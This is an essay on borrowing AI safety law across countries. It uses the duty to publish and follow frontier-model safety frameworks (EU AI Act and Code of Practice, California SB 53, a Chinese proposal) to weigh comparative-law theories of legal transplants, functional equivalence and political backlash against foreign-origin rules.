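# Adopting another country's AI safety rules: wording, purpose and political backlash

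## What it means to take over another country's AI rule

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that moves from one legal system to another. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal scholar, introduced the term in 1974 and thought that most change in most legal systems comes from such borrowing. Lawmakers have borrowed civil codes, bankruptcy procedures, data-protection statutes and, more recently, AI safety law. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, South Korea's legislature passed an AI Basic Act that December, and several American states have since written laws, including California's SB 53, for the most capable models.

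Borrowed law often meets resistance. Some of it is opposition to what the rule requires, which would arise whoever had written it. Some is origin backlash, which is opposition to a rule because of where it comes from. One proposal for avoiding origin backlash is to drop the foreign text and use domestic legal materials to write a rule that serves the same purpose. This makes sense only if a rule's purpose can be separated from its text, and lawyers have a term for each.

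A rule's form is its wording, its categories, the legal instrument that carries it, the body that enforces it and its name. Its function is the problem it addresses and the behaviour it changes in practice. Anyone can check the form in the official journal, but the function is harder to check because it depends on what companies and officials do once the rule is in force, and outsiders can't see much of that. A rule with a different form that produces the same change in behaviour is a functional equivalent, just as speed bumps and speed cameras both slow drivers down.

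### The duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework

Many AI rules require developers to have a safety framework, so this duty makes a good running example. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. A company might commit to test each new model for the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that exceeds a set threshold until safeguards are in place.

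Some companies wrote such documents before any law required them, and 20 leading AI companies agreed to do so in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, compares those commitments with six American state bills, the EU's code for advanced models and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. All nine provide for a safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of the model's risks and measures to reduce them.

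California's law and the EU's code both call for a framework, but the details differ. Under California's law, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish its framework, and review it every year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies that sign the EU's code promise to create, implement and update a framework, notify the regulator of it, and decide whether to go ahead with a model based on its risk assessment. The public gets only summaries, and only "as necessary", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Californian drafters put more weight on scrutiny by outside readers, while the European drafters relied more on an official who can ask questions.

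### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the EU's version may come to shape what the rest of the world expects of developers. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies in every member state without further national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, sorts AI systems into four tiers by potential harm. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring; puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices; requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes; and leaves most other systems alone.

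The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Providers of the most advanced ones must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSIS calls these four duties broadly worded, and the Code of Practice turns them into a safety framework. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties, but it may show compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. EU law therefore allows functional equivalents to the Code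 within the EU itself.

As of early December 2026, the Act is partly in operation. In July the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards appear. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the amendment also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with effect from 2 December 2026.

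The postponement does not affect the safety-framework duty. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests dealt with model safety, security and independent outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic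 about safety incidents.

### Form and function in the example

A government that adopts this duty can keep or replace four parts of its form: the legal instrument, the threshold, the regulator and the vocabulary. The EU uses a binding regulation with a voluntary code attached, while an American state would pass a single statute. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and the AI Office can also designate a smaller model. American state laws mostly start at 10²⁶ and add a revenue test. The EU's regulator is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. European drafters use the term "systemic risk", while American drafters use "catastrophic risk".

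The rule's function is to make sure somebody finds a model's dangerous capabilities and acts on the finding before the model does harm. EU legislators describe this in the Act's preamble, where the European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation before a model first reaches the market. That evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

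Some changes in a rule's form, however, also change what it does. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A legislature that raises the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ changes only one digit, but it exempts about five in six of these models. The choice of which harms to list also matters. The EU's legal definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, includes harm to public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The American bills cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes and, in most cases, loss of control over the AI, with thresholds of about 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. Whether an adopted rule still serves its original purpose therefore depends on how broadly that purpose is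 stated. Both versions can serve to catch dangerous capabilities in the largest models, but only the European one serves if the purpose includes protecting people from mass manipulation.

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched companies' public documents for statements that matched the safety measures in a late draft of the Code. CSIS reads the result as showing a great deal of agreement. A rule that writes down what companies already say they do may change nothing when it takes effect, and its function is then to stop them from backing out. Documents also don't prove conduct. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of AI companies, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. For this duty, a framework on a company's website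 is evidence of form, while evidence of function would be a test that the company ran before release and a release that it delayed because of the result.

### How much a borrower takes, and how freely

Two political scientists, David Dolowitz and David Marsh, supplied a widely used vocabulary for degrees of borrowing. Their subject is policy transfer, in which people use knowledge of policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting to develop their own in another. In *Learning from Abroad*, an article of 2000, they distinguish four degrees:

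- Copying is direct and complete. A legislature would translate the safety chapter of the EU's Code and keep both the 10²⁵ threshold and the phrase "systemic risk".
- In emulation the borrower takes the ideas behind the policy and leaves the details. It might draft its own statute under which developers must publish a framework and stick to it.
- Combination mixes several models, for example the EU's decision on whether to proceed with the compulsory outside evaluation in the Illinois bill S.B. 315.
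- Inspiration is the loosest. A minister reads the Code and, instead of asking for frameworks, sets up a state testing laboratory.

Emulation is used here in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense, which concerns how much of the original remains. Researchers who study how policies spread use the word differently. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) use it to describe motive: policymakers adopt something because it seems the appropriate thing to do, whatever its results elsewhere.

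Earlier studies of "lesson drawing" had assumed that governments borrow rationally and by choice. According to Benson and Jordan (2011), Dolowitz and Marsh coined "policy transfer" in 1996 to cover coercion as well. Their scale runs from voluntary to forced adoption. At the voluntary end, a government studies a foreign rule and picks what suits it. Further along are governments that choose with poor information, feel they must adopt a rule to be accepted abroad, have a treaty to honour, or want a loan or membership that is conditional on the rule. At the other end, a foreign power imposes the rule outright. This scale doesn't measure how much of the rule a government takes, since an occupier can dictate the exact text or insist only on a result, and a government acting freely may copy a text word for word out of admiration or haste.

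Dolowitz and Marsh's scheme makes policy transfer look more orderly than it is. *Politics, Power and Policy transfer* objects that they present it as a logical series of steps with a beginning, an end and a limited number of participants.

Aydin points out in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad* that it is often hard to tell from outside whether a powerful partner imposed a policy, officials imitated it without much thought, or they learned from it.

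With safety frameworks, it is hard to tell who borrowed from whom. CSIS doubts that its nine texts agree because Europe exported its model. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a computing threshold that most of the state bills still use and that EU negotiators took as a benchmark. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. This evidence of shared people and overlapping dates is circumstantial, but if CSIS's account is right, the duty has no single origin. People on either side of the Atlantic could then find some evidence that it came from the other. Backlash may depend more on where opponents believe a rule came from than on its actual history.

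### Four outcomes

Since form and function can each survive or not, a borrowed rule can end up in four places.

| Outcome | How it would look for the safety-framework duty |
|---|---|
| Form and function both kept | The borrower adopts the EU's text, threshold and vocabulary. Developers test before release and hold back models that fail. |
| Form changed, function kept | A domestic regulator makes the same testing a condition of a licence or a government contract, in local terms. Developers behave as they would under the EU's text. |
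| Form kept, function lost | The borrower adopts the EU's text. Developers file frameworks, nobody reads them, and decisions about release go on as before. |
| Both lost | A local statute with a new name asks for a statement of principles. Nobody has to test a model or act on a result. |

Real cases will fall between these categories, and a rule can move from one to another as a regulator gains staff or loses interest. The baseline is a harder problem, because saying that a borrower kept a rule's function assumes that the original had one. The EU has been able to enforce its duties for general-purpose models only since August 2026, and the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). For now, one can compare a borrowed version with what European legislators intended, but hardly at all with what they have achieved.

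A faithful copy can also fail because the original rule is flawed. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that EU legislators modeled the AI Act on product-safety law, which defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Some harms to fundamental rights don't fit this formula, because they can't be quantified or because they build up from many small injuries. Countries that copied the Act's approach would also copy this gap, so spreading the text would work against the values behind it. Almada and Radu wrote before the Act was final, and they were concerned more with rights than with dangerous capabilities. Still, their argument is a reason to doubt that staying close to the original text is the safe way to keep its purpose.

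### How to recognise backlash

Opposition to a rule is visible when a governor vetoes the bill, a legislature repeals or postpones the law, or a regulator does not use its powers. Other signs are public attacks that name the country the rule came from, clauses dropped between the first draft and the final text, and changes to the rule's name.

Most of these traces show that someone objected, but not what they objected to. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the part of his veto message that CSIS quotes, he objects to the bill's content, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. CSIS adds that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. In New York, legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition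 to what the clause required.

Delay is just as ambiguous. The EU postponed high-risk duties that it had written itself, so foreign origin cannot be the reason. In recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators say that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made the burden heavier than they had expected. If a country that had borrowed the Act postponed the same duties for the same practical reasons, an observer could easily think it resented Brussels. Weak enforcement can be misread in a similar way, since an office with a few dozen staff may leave companies alone because it has too few people.

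The American government dropped the word "safety", which had gone out of favour, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the work continued. The renamed body then agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

Attacks that name the foreign source are the only direct evidence that opponents object to a rule's origin, but they can mislead. A company that dislikes the cost of a rule may call it foreign because the word wins votes. Drafters who expect trouble may keep quiet about their source, so opponents never learn of it and the record shows no hostility. Some complaints are about both the rule's origin and its content, such as the complaint that it would give a foreign body the final say over domestic firms.

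To separate origin backlash from opposition to content, researchers need to compare reactions to the same requirement when only its supposed source changes. If opposition falls when a domestic label replaces the foreign one, the drop is origin backlash and the remaining opposition is to the content. Legislative votes almost never allow this comparison, because legislators vote on one text with one history. Survey researchers can create it by showing the same rule to randomly chosen groups and telling each group that it comes from a different country, though opposing a rule in a survey is very different from vetoing it.

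## Two opposed views: that legal texts travel well, and that they cannot travel

Comparative lawyers have argued for half a century about whether a rule's origin matters. They draw mostly on contract, property and family law, and they study whether an imported rule works, not whether voters resent it. Even so, the two sides would give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to copy the text of the EU's AI rules.

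### Watson: borrowing is the normal way to make law

In the nineteenth century a school of German jurists taught that law expresses the spirit of a people. Watson's *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974) argues that most law operates in societies very different from the ones that produced it. His examples range from rules about goring oxen in the ancient Near East to Roman law in Scotland and English law in New Zealand. Another example, which his fiercest critic, Pierre Legrand, repeats in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’* (1997), is a set of rules on the property of married couples. These rules began with the Visigoths, became general law in the Iberian peninsula, and spread from Spain to California and then to other western states.

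Watson attributed this to the habits of lawyers. *Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) summarises his view that lawyers would rather take a rule from a foreign system than invent one, because they have to argue from precedent and authority. In a later chapter, also called *Legal Transplants*, Watson wrote that borrowing may serve neither society nor even its rulers, but is efficient for lawmakers because "It saves them from thinking!" He added that a foreign rule can shape the law of a country that rejects it. The French civil code's law on civil wrongs, for example, owes much to Roman rules that its drafters rejected. Similarly, a parliament could debate the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, reject it, and still adopt a different computing threshold.

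Watson dismissed the idea that national habits of thought prevent laws from moving between countries. In a passage Legrand quotes, Watson discusses attempts to unify English and Scottish contract law. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission had reported that the two teams approached apparent common ground with opposed ways of thinking. Watson found this too academic. He said the rules were already similar, and that practising lawyers and business people in both countries noticed only differences in the rules, often with irritation. He thought it would be fairly easy to draft a single basic code of private law for the whole Western world.

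Watson's history is strong evidence that legislatures can adopt foreign texts and that the texts last, but weaker evidence that they keep serving the same purpose. According to Legrand, Watson wanted comparative lawyers to study whether similar rules exist, not how they operate in society, so he mostly counted texts that survived. Many of the rules he studied also require little from the state. If a rule sets when the buyer of goods takes over the risk, merchants can follow it on their own, and a court gets involved only if they disagree. But a duty to test AI models requires a regulator to keep monitoring companies that would often prefer to launch their models sooner.

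### The practical case for copying the EU's wording

Compliance staff at AI companies resemble Watson's irritated business people. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), the EU's scheme requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality-management system, prepare technical documentation, keep logs, put the system through a conformity assessment, attach the CE mark and register. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when their systems have results for people inside it, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes. A firm in Nairobi or São Paulo with European customers therefore has to compile the file anyway. If its own legislature adopts the same wording, the firm can use that file for both regulators, but if the legislature invents other categories, the firm's lawyers must work out how the two sets line up and defend their answer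 to both. EU legislators similarly let makers of some products already covered by older safety laws combine the AI paperwork with the paperwork for those laws.

Copying also saves the government work. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and legislators took three years to adopt it. A ministry with a few lawyers could translate the result much faster. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that the first regulation on an issue would be the most likely to be imitated, and noted that every government that regulates AI has to decide what requirements the systems must meet.

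A country that keeps the original wording of a borrowed law can also use the commentary on it. Officials who adopt the term "systemic risk" can consult the EU's Code of Practice, the Commission's guidelines and, in time, the judgments of the EU's courts. Regulators who require the same test under the same definition could also accept each other's results. A developer would then test a model once for its ability to help with biological weapons, instead of repeating the test in every country where it sells the model. Small states would gain the most, because few of them have the specialists to run such a test themselves.

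These benefits last only as long as the two laws have the same wording. When the EU amended its Act in July 2026, any country that had copied the 2024 text was left with a different law from the EU's. To keep up, its legislators would have to pass every EU amendment, and their opponents could say with some justification that the EU was writing the country's law. Mutual recognition also requires trust between regulators. The AI Office would be unlikely to accept another regulator's test just because the statute behind it copied the EU's wording.

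### Legrand: only the words cross the border

Legrand, who teaches at the Sorbonne, denies that legal transplants happen at all. He argues that a rule consists of words and the meaning people give them. Part of that meaning comes from the reader, and readers learn how to read law from their upbringing as well as their training. For Legrand, an English child is already a common lawyer in the making. When a legislature adopts foreign words, local lawyers read them with local assumptions, so in his view the same words take on a different meaning and become a different rule. Teubner quotes him as saying that the meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another".

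Legrand's best example comes from England. In *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), the House of Lords decided that people with a public-law complaint must apply for judicial review and may not bring an ordinary lawsuit. The distinction between public and private law had become important in nineteenth-century France, alongside inquisitorial court procedure, a distinct state administration and judges who were expert in it. England had none of these, and its lawyers argued widely over which cases were public and whether the distinction made sense at all. Legrand concludes that they had noticed a French rule but ended up with an English one.

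The EU's phrase "systemic risk" could also change meaning in the United States. American lawyers know it mainly from banking regulation and might look for harm that spreads from one firm to another, but the European definition also covers damage to fundamental rights. The meaning of a word like "appropriate" would vary even more, because an official who is used to negotiating with companies and a judge who is used to hearing two sides argue may not expect the same effort from a developer.

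Teubner objects that Legrand can't account for the many transfers among Western societies that went quickly and smoothly. Legrand concedes that he has not yet shown empirically that the sale rules Watson traced from Rome to France and Prussia differ. He also establishes only that a borrowed rule differs from its original, and Watson replied that he had long held this view himself. An official in Brasília and one in Brussels could understand "systemic risk" differently and still both require a developer to test its model before release. Safety frameworks are also unusual because the first people to interpret that duty are compliance staff at a few companies that operate in many countries, and they may well apply the same reading in each.

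### Teubner: an import changes the law around it

Gunther Teubner, then at the London School of Economics, thought the word "transplant" was misleading because it allows for only two outcomes, rejection or acceptance. He preferred "legal irritant" because a foreign rule disturbs the law around it, and lawyers respond by reinterpreting both the new rule and their existing ones, with results that nobody planned.

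Teubner's test case was good faith in British contract law. In 1993 the EU issued a directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which Britain put into regulations the following year. A term is unfair under the directive if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Continental lawyers had long worked with good faith, but British judges had refused to. In *Walford v Miles* (1992) they called it unworkable and "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Teubner expected that British judges, now required to apply the concept, would remake it, partly because they were common lawyers and partly because firms in Britain and on the continent work within different economic cultures. He therefore expected an attempt to unify European contract law to produce new divisions.

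Teubner called this forecast a guess. About a decade later, a Lord Chancellor still credited the absence of any general duty of good faith with making English law predictable. That suggests English lawyers had confined the imported good-faith test to consumer contracts. It also partly supports Teubner, since English law had acquired a new division by applying the test to those contracts without recognising a general duty elsewhere.

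For example, a country where people sue readily might copy the EU's duty to write and follow an AI safety framework, with its drafters expecting a regulator to enforce it. If plaintiffs' lawyers treated each published commitment as a promise, companies might respond by committing to less, leaving the country with vaguer frameworks and more litigation. This could happen without any hostility to Europe, and a statute written at home could have the same effect. But the theory predicts surprises without specifying which ones, so almost any outcome fits it.

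### Kahn-Freund: rules about power travel worst

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), the German-British comparative lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund argued that a rule travels less well the more it depends on how a country distributes power. This is closer to a test than Watson's or Legrand's view, because they each give one answer for law in general, while Kahn-Freund's criterion can be applied separately to each part of a rule. His article appeared a few months before Watson's book, and *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und -transformation* credits the two men with introducing the transplant metaphor at almost the same time.

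Some parts of the safety-framework duty are easier to transfer to another country than others. A method for testing whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen depends on biology and computing, so it should work much the same under any government. The duty to publish the framework is harder to transfer, because it does little unless journalists and researchers are free to read the document and complain.

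The regulator is the part of a borrowed AI law most likely to fail. Companies take the EU's AI Office seriously because they want to sell in Europe. A ministry elsewhere can copy all of the Office's powers into its statute, but whether its officials can use them depends on who appoints those officials, whether the courts will back them, whether their own minister is trying to attract an AI developer's data centres, and whether the developer would mind losing the country's market. In the United States, there is also a dispute over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, and adopting a European text would not settle it.

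Rewriting the regulator's powers in domestic legal language would solve none of this. If Kahn-Freund is right, the drafters would have to give the regulator's role to a body that already has some power over developers, such as one that grants licences or awards government contracts. But his test is a rough guide, because nearly every regulatory statute redistributes some power and he does not say how much is too much.

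### Ill-fitting, colonial, unconstitutional: the objections in AI policy

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, has put a mild version of Legrand's point to governments that might use the AI Act as a template. She said the Act "won't necessarily port neatly" because much depends on the adopting country's constitutional protections and democratic context.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report similar worries about poorer countries. Critics say that European rules assume different social norms and economies, and a greater capacity for enforcement. Okolo and Raji contrast these rules with the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which groups risks under four headings: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. The risks include electronic waste, data centres that threaten water supplies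 and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. A government that copied the EU's four tiers would give much of this little attention.

The comparison is not quite fair, since the strategy is non-binding guidance and can therefore be broad. Drafting a law at home doesn't guarantee a good fit either. Okolo and Raji mention criticism of a Kenyan bill for its narrow approach and lack of effective enforcement. They themselves fault a Nigerian bill for not sorting risks into levels as the EU does, so even writers who object to European dominance judge bills by the European scheme. And a state that lacks the staff to enforce a European text will have the same trouble with its own.

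The charge of colonialism is a stronger objection than poor fit. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that firms and governments mostly adopt EU rules to avoid fines or exclusion from the market, and that such compliance isn't consent. They add that European ideas of liberty and rights arose from particular European conflicts, and that European jurists have a record of presenting these ideas as universal to deny others sovereignty. Francisco de Vitoria used natural law to justify the Spanish conquest of the Americas. In 1883 James Lorimer proposed a formal ranking of peoples by their capacity for civilisation.

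Mei and Broyde suspect that the same pattern is returning with AI law, citing Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024. Like the AI Act, the bill stresses human dignity, sets rights-based limits on the use of AI and addresses algorithmic bias. They find nothing in it about national sovereignty over data infrastructure, and ask how much of Brazil is left in the text. Shared wording is not enough to support so serious a charge, which would need evidence that Brazil had no real choice. The peoples Vitoria wrote about had no vote, whereas Brazil's elected senators may have agreed with the European values or simply found the text convenient.

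American critics have their own reasons for rejecting the European model. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) argue that EU technology law grew out of Europe's need to prevent conflict between states and hold a union of them together. They think its language of rights disguises risk management, so other democracies have no moral duty to adopt it. They don't claim that the American approach is better, and they accept that some European tools may be worth borrowing. Their argument counts against copying the Act in the belief that anyone who respects rights would choose it. It has little bearing on the safety-framework duty, because the drafters of that duty openly present it as a way to manage risk.

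Mei and Broyde add a constitutional objection. They hold that public power over or through AI is legitimate only if the people subject to it have authorised it through their representative institutions. They draw this principle from early modern Protestant thought and from American doctrines on federalism, the delegation of lawmaking and compelled speech. On this principle, if Congress ordered developers to follow the EU's Code, including all later versions, it would be handing lawmaking to people no American had elected. Setting out the same requirements in the statute itself would solve that problem. The compelled speech objection would remain, because a developer that objects to publishing its framework could equally object to a Californian law. Mei and Broyde also criticise the American state-by-state approach on grounds of authorisation, so only part of their complaint is about foreign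 origin.

### What each view predicts

Most of these arguments predate AI law, but they imply fairly definite expectations for it.

| View | A copied AI rule | A rewritten AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | Works, and lawyers soon treat it as ordinary law | Also works, but costs more to draft and means a second compliance file |
| Legrand | Becomes a different rule under the same words | Is a local rule from the start, with no guarantee that the foreign purpose came with it |
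| Teubner | Unsettles the law around it in ways nobody planned | Does the same if the demand is new to the country, however familiar the wording |
| Kahn-Freund | Testing methods carry over and enforcement powers often fail | Does no better unless the drafters also fit the regulator to local power |
| Mei and Broyde | Lacks authority even where firms comply | Gains authority if the people it governs authorised it through their own institutions |

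Watson's and Legrand's opposed views both create difficulties for the proposal to keep a foreign rule's purpose and rebuild its form. If Watson is right, rebuilding the form is mostly wasted effort, except perhaps as a way to placate people who dislike the rule's source. If Legrand is right, drafters can't cleanly separate a purpose from a foreign text, because they will read the purpose, like the wording, through their own legal culture. The proposal needs a middle position, in which people from different legal cultures can agree on what a rule is for, but its wording still affects how it works or how the public receives it.

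How one company behaves could help to decide between the two views. Suppose a developer sells in the EU and in a country that has copied the EU's text. If it runs the same biological-weapons test for both regulators and delays the release in both places when the model fails, Legrand's difference in meaning has had no practical effect. If it sends both regulators the same document but delays the release only in the EU, the text has travelled as Watson said it would, but the country that copied it has not gained the same protection.

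## The view that the purpose should be carried over and the form rebuilt

A view between Watson's and Legrand's is that a government can agree with foreigners about a problem and still solve it with its own tools. Comparative lawyers provided a method for finding those tools, and a scholar of international relations explained why people might accept the result.

### Functionalism: start from the problem

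Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, two German jurists who wrote a standard textbook on comparative law, called functionality the basic principle of its method. A researcher who follows them first describes a problem without using any country's legal terms, then looks for the rules that deal with it. For example, the researcher should ask how a foreign country protects people from being held to a bargain they never seriously meant, rather than what formalities it requires for a contract, because the second question would seem to have no answer where there are no formalities. One country may require people to see a notary and another may let them cancel within a fortnight, and a functionalist would compare the two rules.

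For AI, a functionalist would ask who finds out that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and what that person can do about it, rather than whether a country has a chapter on systemic risk. The answer might be in the country's rules on exports, public procurement or hazardous biology.

Zweigert and Kötz presumed that developed legal systems reach similar practical results by different routes, except on subjects full of moral disagreement, such as family law and inheritance. Their presumption probably covers testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons, but not rules on what a chatbot may say about politics. Later scholars tried to make more room for culture. Max-EuP 2012's *Comparative Law*, an encyclopedia entry, describes one such attempt, in which each legal system reaches an equivalent solution in its own cultural way.

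Functionalists developed this method to compare laws, and using it to borrow them is a further step. If a notary and a right to cancel solve the same problem, a legislature that admires one may adopt the other. Functionalists gave little weight to objections about a rule's origin. The nineteenth-century jurist Rudolf von Jhering, whom Zweigert and Kötz quote, thought that only a fool would refuse quinine because it hadn't grown in his own garden. That may be good advice for legislators, but it doesn't explain why their voters would accept a foreign rule.

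### Localization: why a rebuilt norm might be welcome

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), a study of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the political scientist Amitav Acharya explained how foreign norms, or shared expectations about how states should behave, take hold locally. He did not write about statutes or AI. In what he calls localization, local people select, reframe and rebuild a foreign idea until it largely agrees with their existing beliefs and practices. He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, some of whom had rejected the theory that conquerors and traders brought Indian civilisation to the region. They argued that local rulers sent for Indian ideas themselves because those ideas made their rule look more legitimate.

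Acharya thinks localization is more likely under four conditions:

- Local leaders believe that the foreign norm can strengthen institutions they already run, without changing their identity.
- Existing local norms are strong, so replacing them would be costly.
- The norm has credible local advocates, whom people see as defenders of local values and not as agents of outsiders.
- The community has a strong sense of being unlike others.

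The process usually starts with resistance, and Acharya accepts that people may fear a norm simply because it is foreign. Local advocates then describe it in familiar terms, graft it onto an existing norm and prune the parts that don't fit. If they succeed, the older institution gains prestige. Supporters of "non-provocative defence" in the Soviet Union similarly revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history, which reassured critics that they weren't simply borrowing from the West.

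ASEAN considered two foreign ideas in the 1990s. The first, common security, came from Cold War Europe. Its advocates in Asia renamed it cooperative security, and after some argument it led to a new Asia-Pacific security institution centred on ASEAN. The second would have loosened ASEAN's rule against interfering in its members' internal affairs. It also had regional names, "constructive intervention" and "flexible engagement", but it produced only some weak policy instruments. Local names were therefore not enough to get an idea adopted. Members could use cooperative security to give ASEAN a larger role, while flexible engagement went against a norm on which they had founded the organisation.

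Acharya's account gives several reasons to expect less origin backlash against a rebuilt rule. Opponents find no foreign phrase or institution in the text to attack. The officials given the new task gain authority, so they have a motive to defend the rule. The rule's advocates have local standing. The rule also rests on a commitment the government has already made, which opponents would have to attack too. But a developer who doesn't want to delay a release will object to the delay whatever the rule is called. And Acharya studied the decisions of governments in a regional organisation, which are weak evidence of how voters or AI companies would react.

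### Safety frameworks under Chinese emergency law

In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) apply much the same approach to AI without using Acharya's terms. They propose that China require safety frameworks, and look to Chinese law and policy for the authority to do so. They presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and revised it in 2026.

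Proponents of this view take the function they want largely from abroad, drawing on the policies of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. By late 2025, none of China's leading AI companies had published a safety framework.

Zhang and colleagues cite the Communist Party leadership as the source of a domestic mandate. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Two months earlier, the authorities had put AI security incidents in the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Under this argument, the safety framework is a way to carry out an instruction that officials already have. It is less clear how seriously they take that instruction. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*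 describes China as more attentive to AI risks than before, but also reports that critics expect Beijing to use talks on the subject as cover for complaints about export controls.

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A safety framework's thresholds and planned safeguards fit under preparedness, and its repeated testing fits under warning. The framework therefore has a place in Chinese law, but these phases don't stop a company from releasing a model.

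China could require safety frameworks and dangerous-capability tests under its Interim Measures on generative AI of August 2023. Companies whose public-facing models could sway public opinion must already register them and pass a security assessment before release. Under a national standard of April 2025, the company keeps records of its training data, data annotation and plan for monitoring the model, and the model then has to pass tests for 31 listed risks. Zhang and colleagues would add the safety framework to the records and dangerous-capability tests to the assessment. At a minimum, the framework would name several thresholds beyond what the current model can do and the safeguards that each would trigger. The 2025 version of their paper suggested that China encourage or require frameworks. The revision goes further and suggests making registration depend on both the framework and the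 tests.

The regulator's capacity is the most persuasive part of the proposal and also the easiest to overrate. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, already makes companies filter training data and test models extensively before release. It can certainly demand another document from them, but judging that document is harder. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials in metaphors and simplified language. The officials may have learned a good deal since, but their experience is with forbidden content, not pathogens. Zhang and colleagues suggest using tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already written, so the CAC would not have to invent them, but someone there would still have to be able to recognise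 a bad result.

The paper uses Chinese policy vocabulary throughout, including emergency preparedness and "tiered management", a phrase from a State Council white paper. It compares capability tests to the seismic monitoring that gives early warning of earthquakes, and notes that its definition of a catastrophe matches both the top tier of China's disaster-relief plan and the definition in SB 53. The revision goes further in this direction and, whatever the reason, would be easier for a Chinese official to quote. The 2025 version argued that the requirement would bring Chinese companies up to the standards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same passage in the revision doesn't mention those three companies and says that China would be formalising its own emerging practices. The revision also replaces "politically sensitive questions" with "content security requirements" in its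 description of the existing tests.

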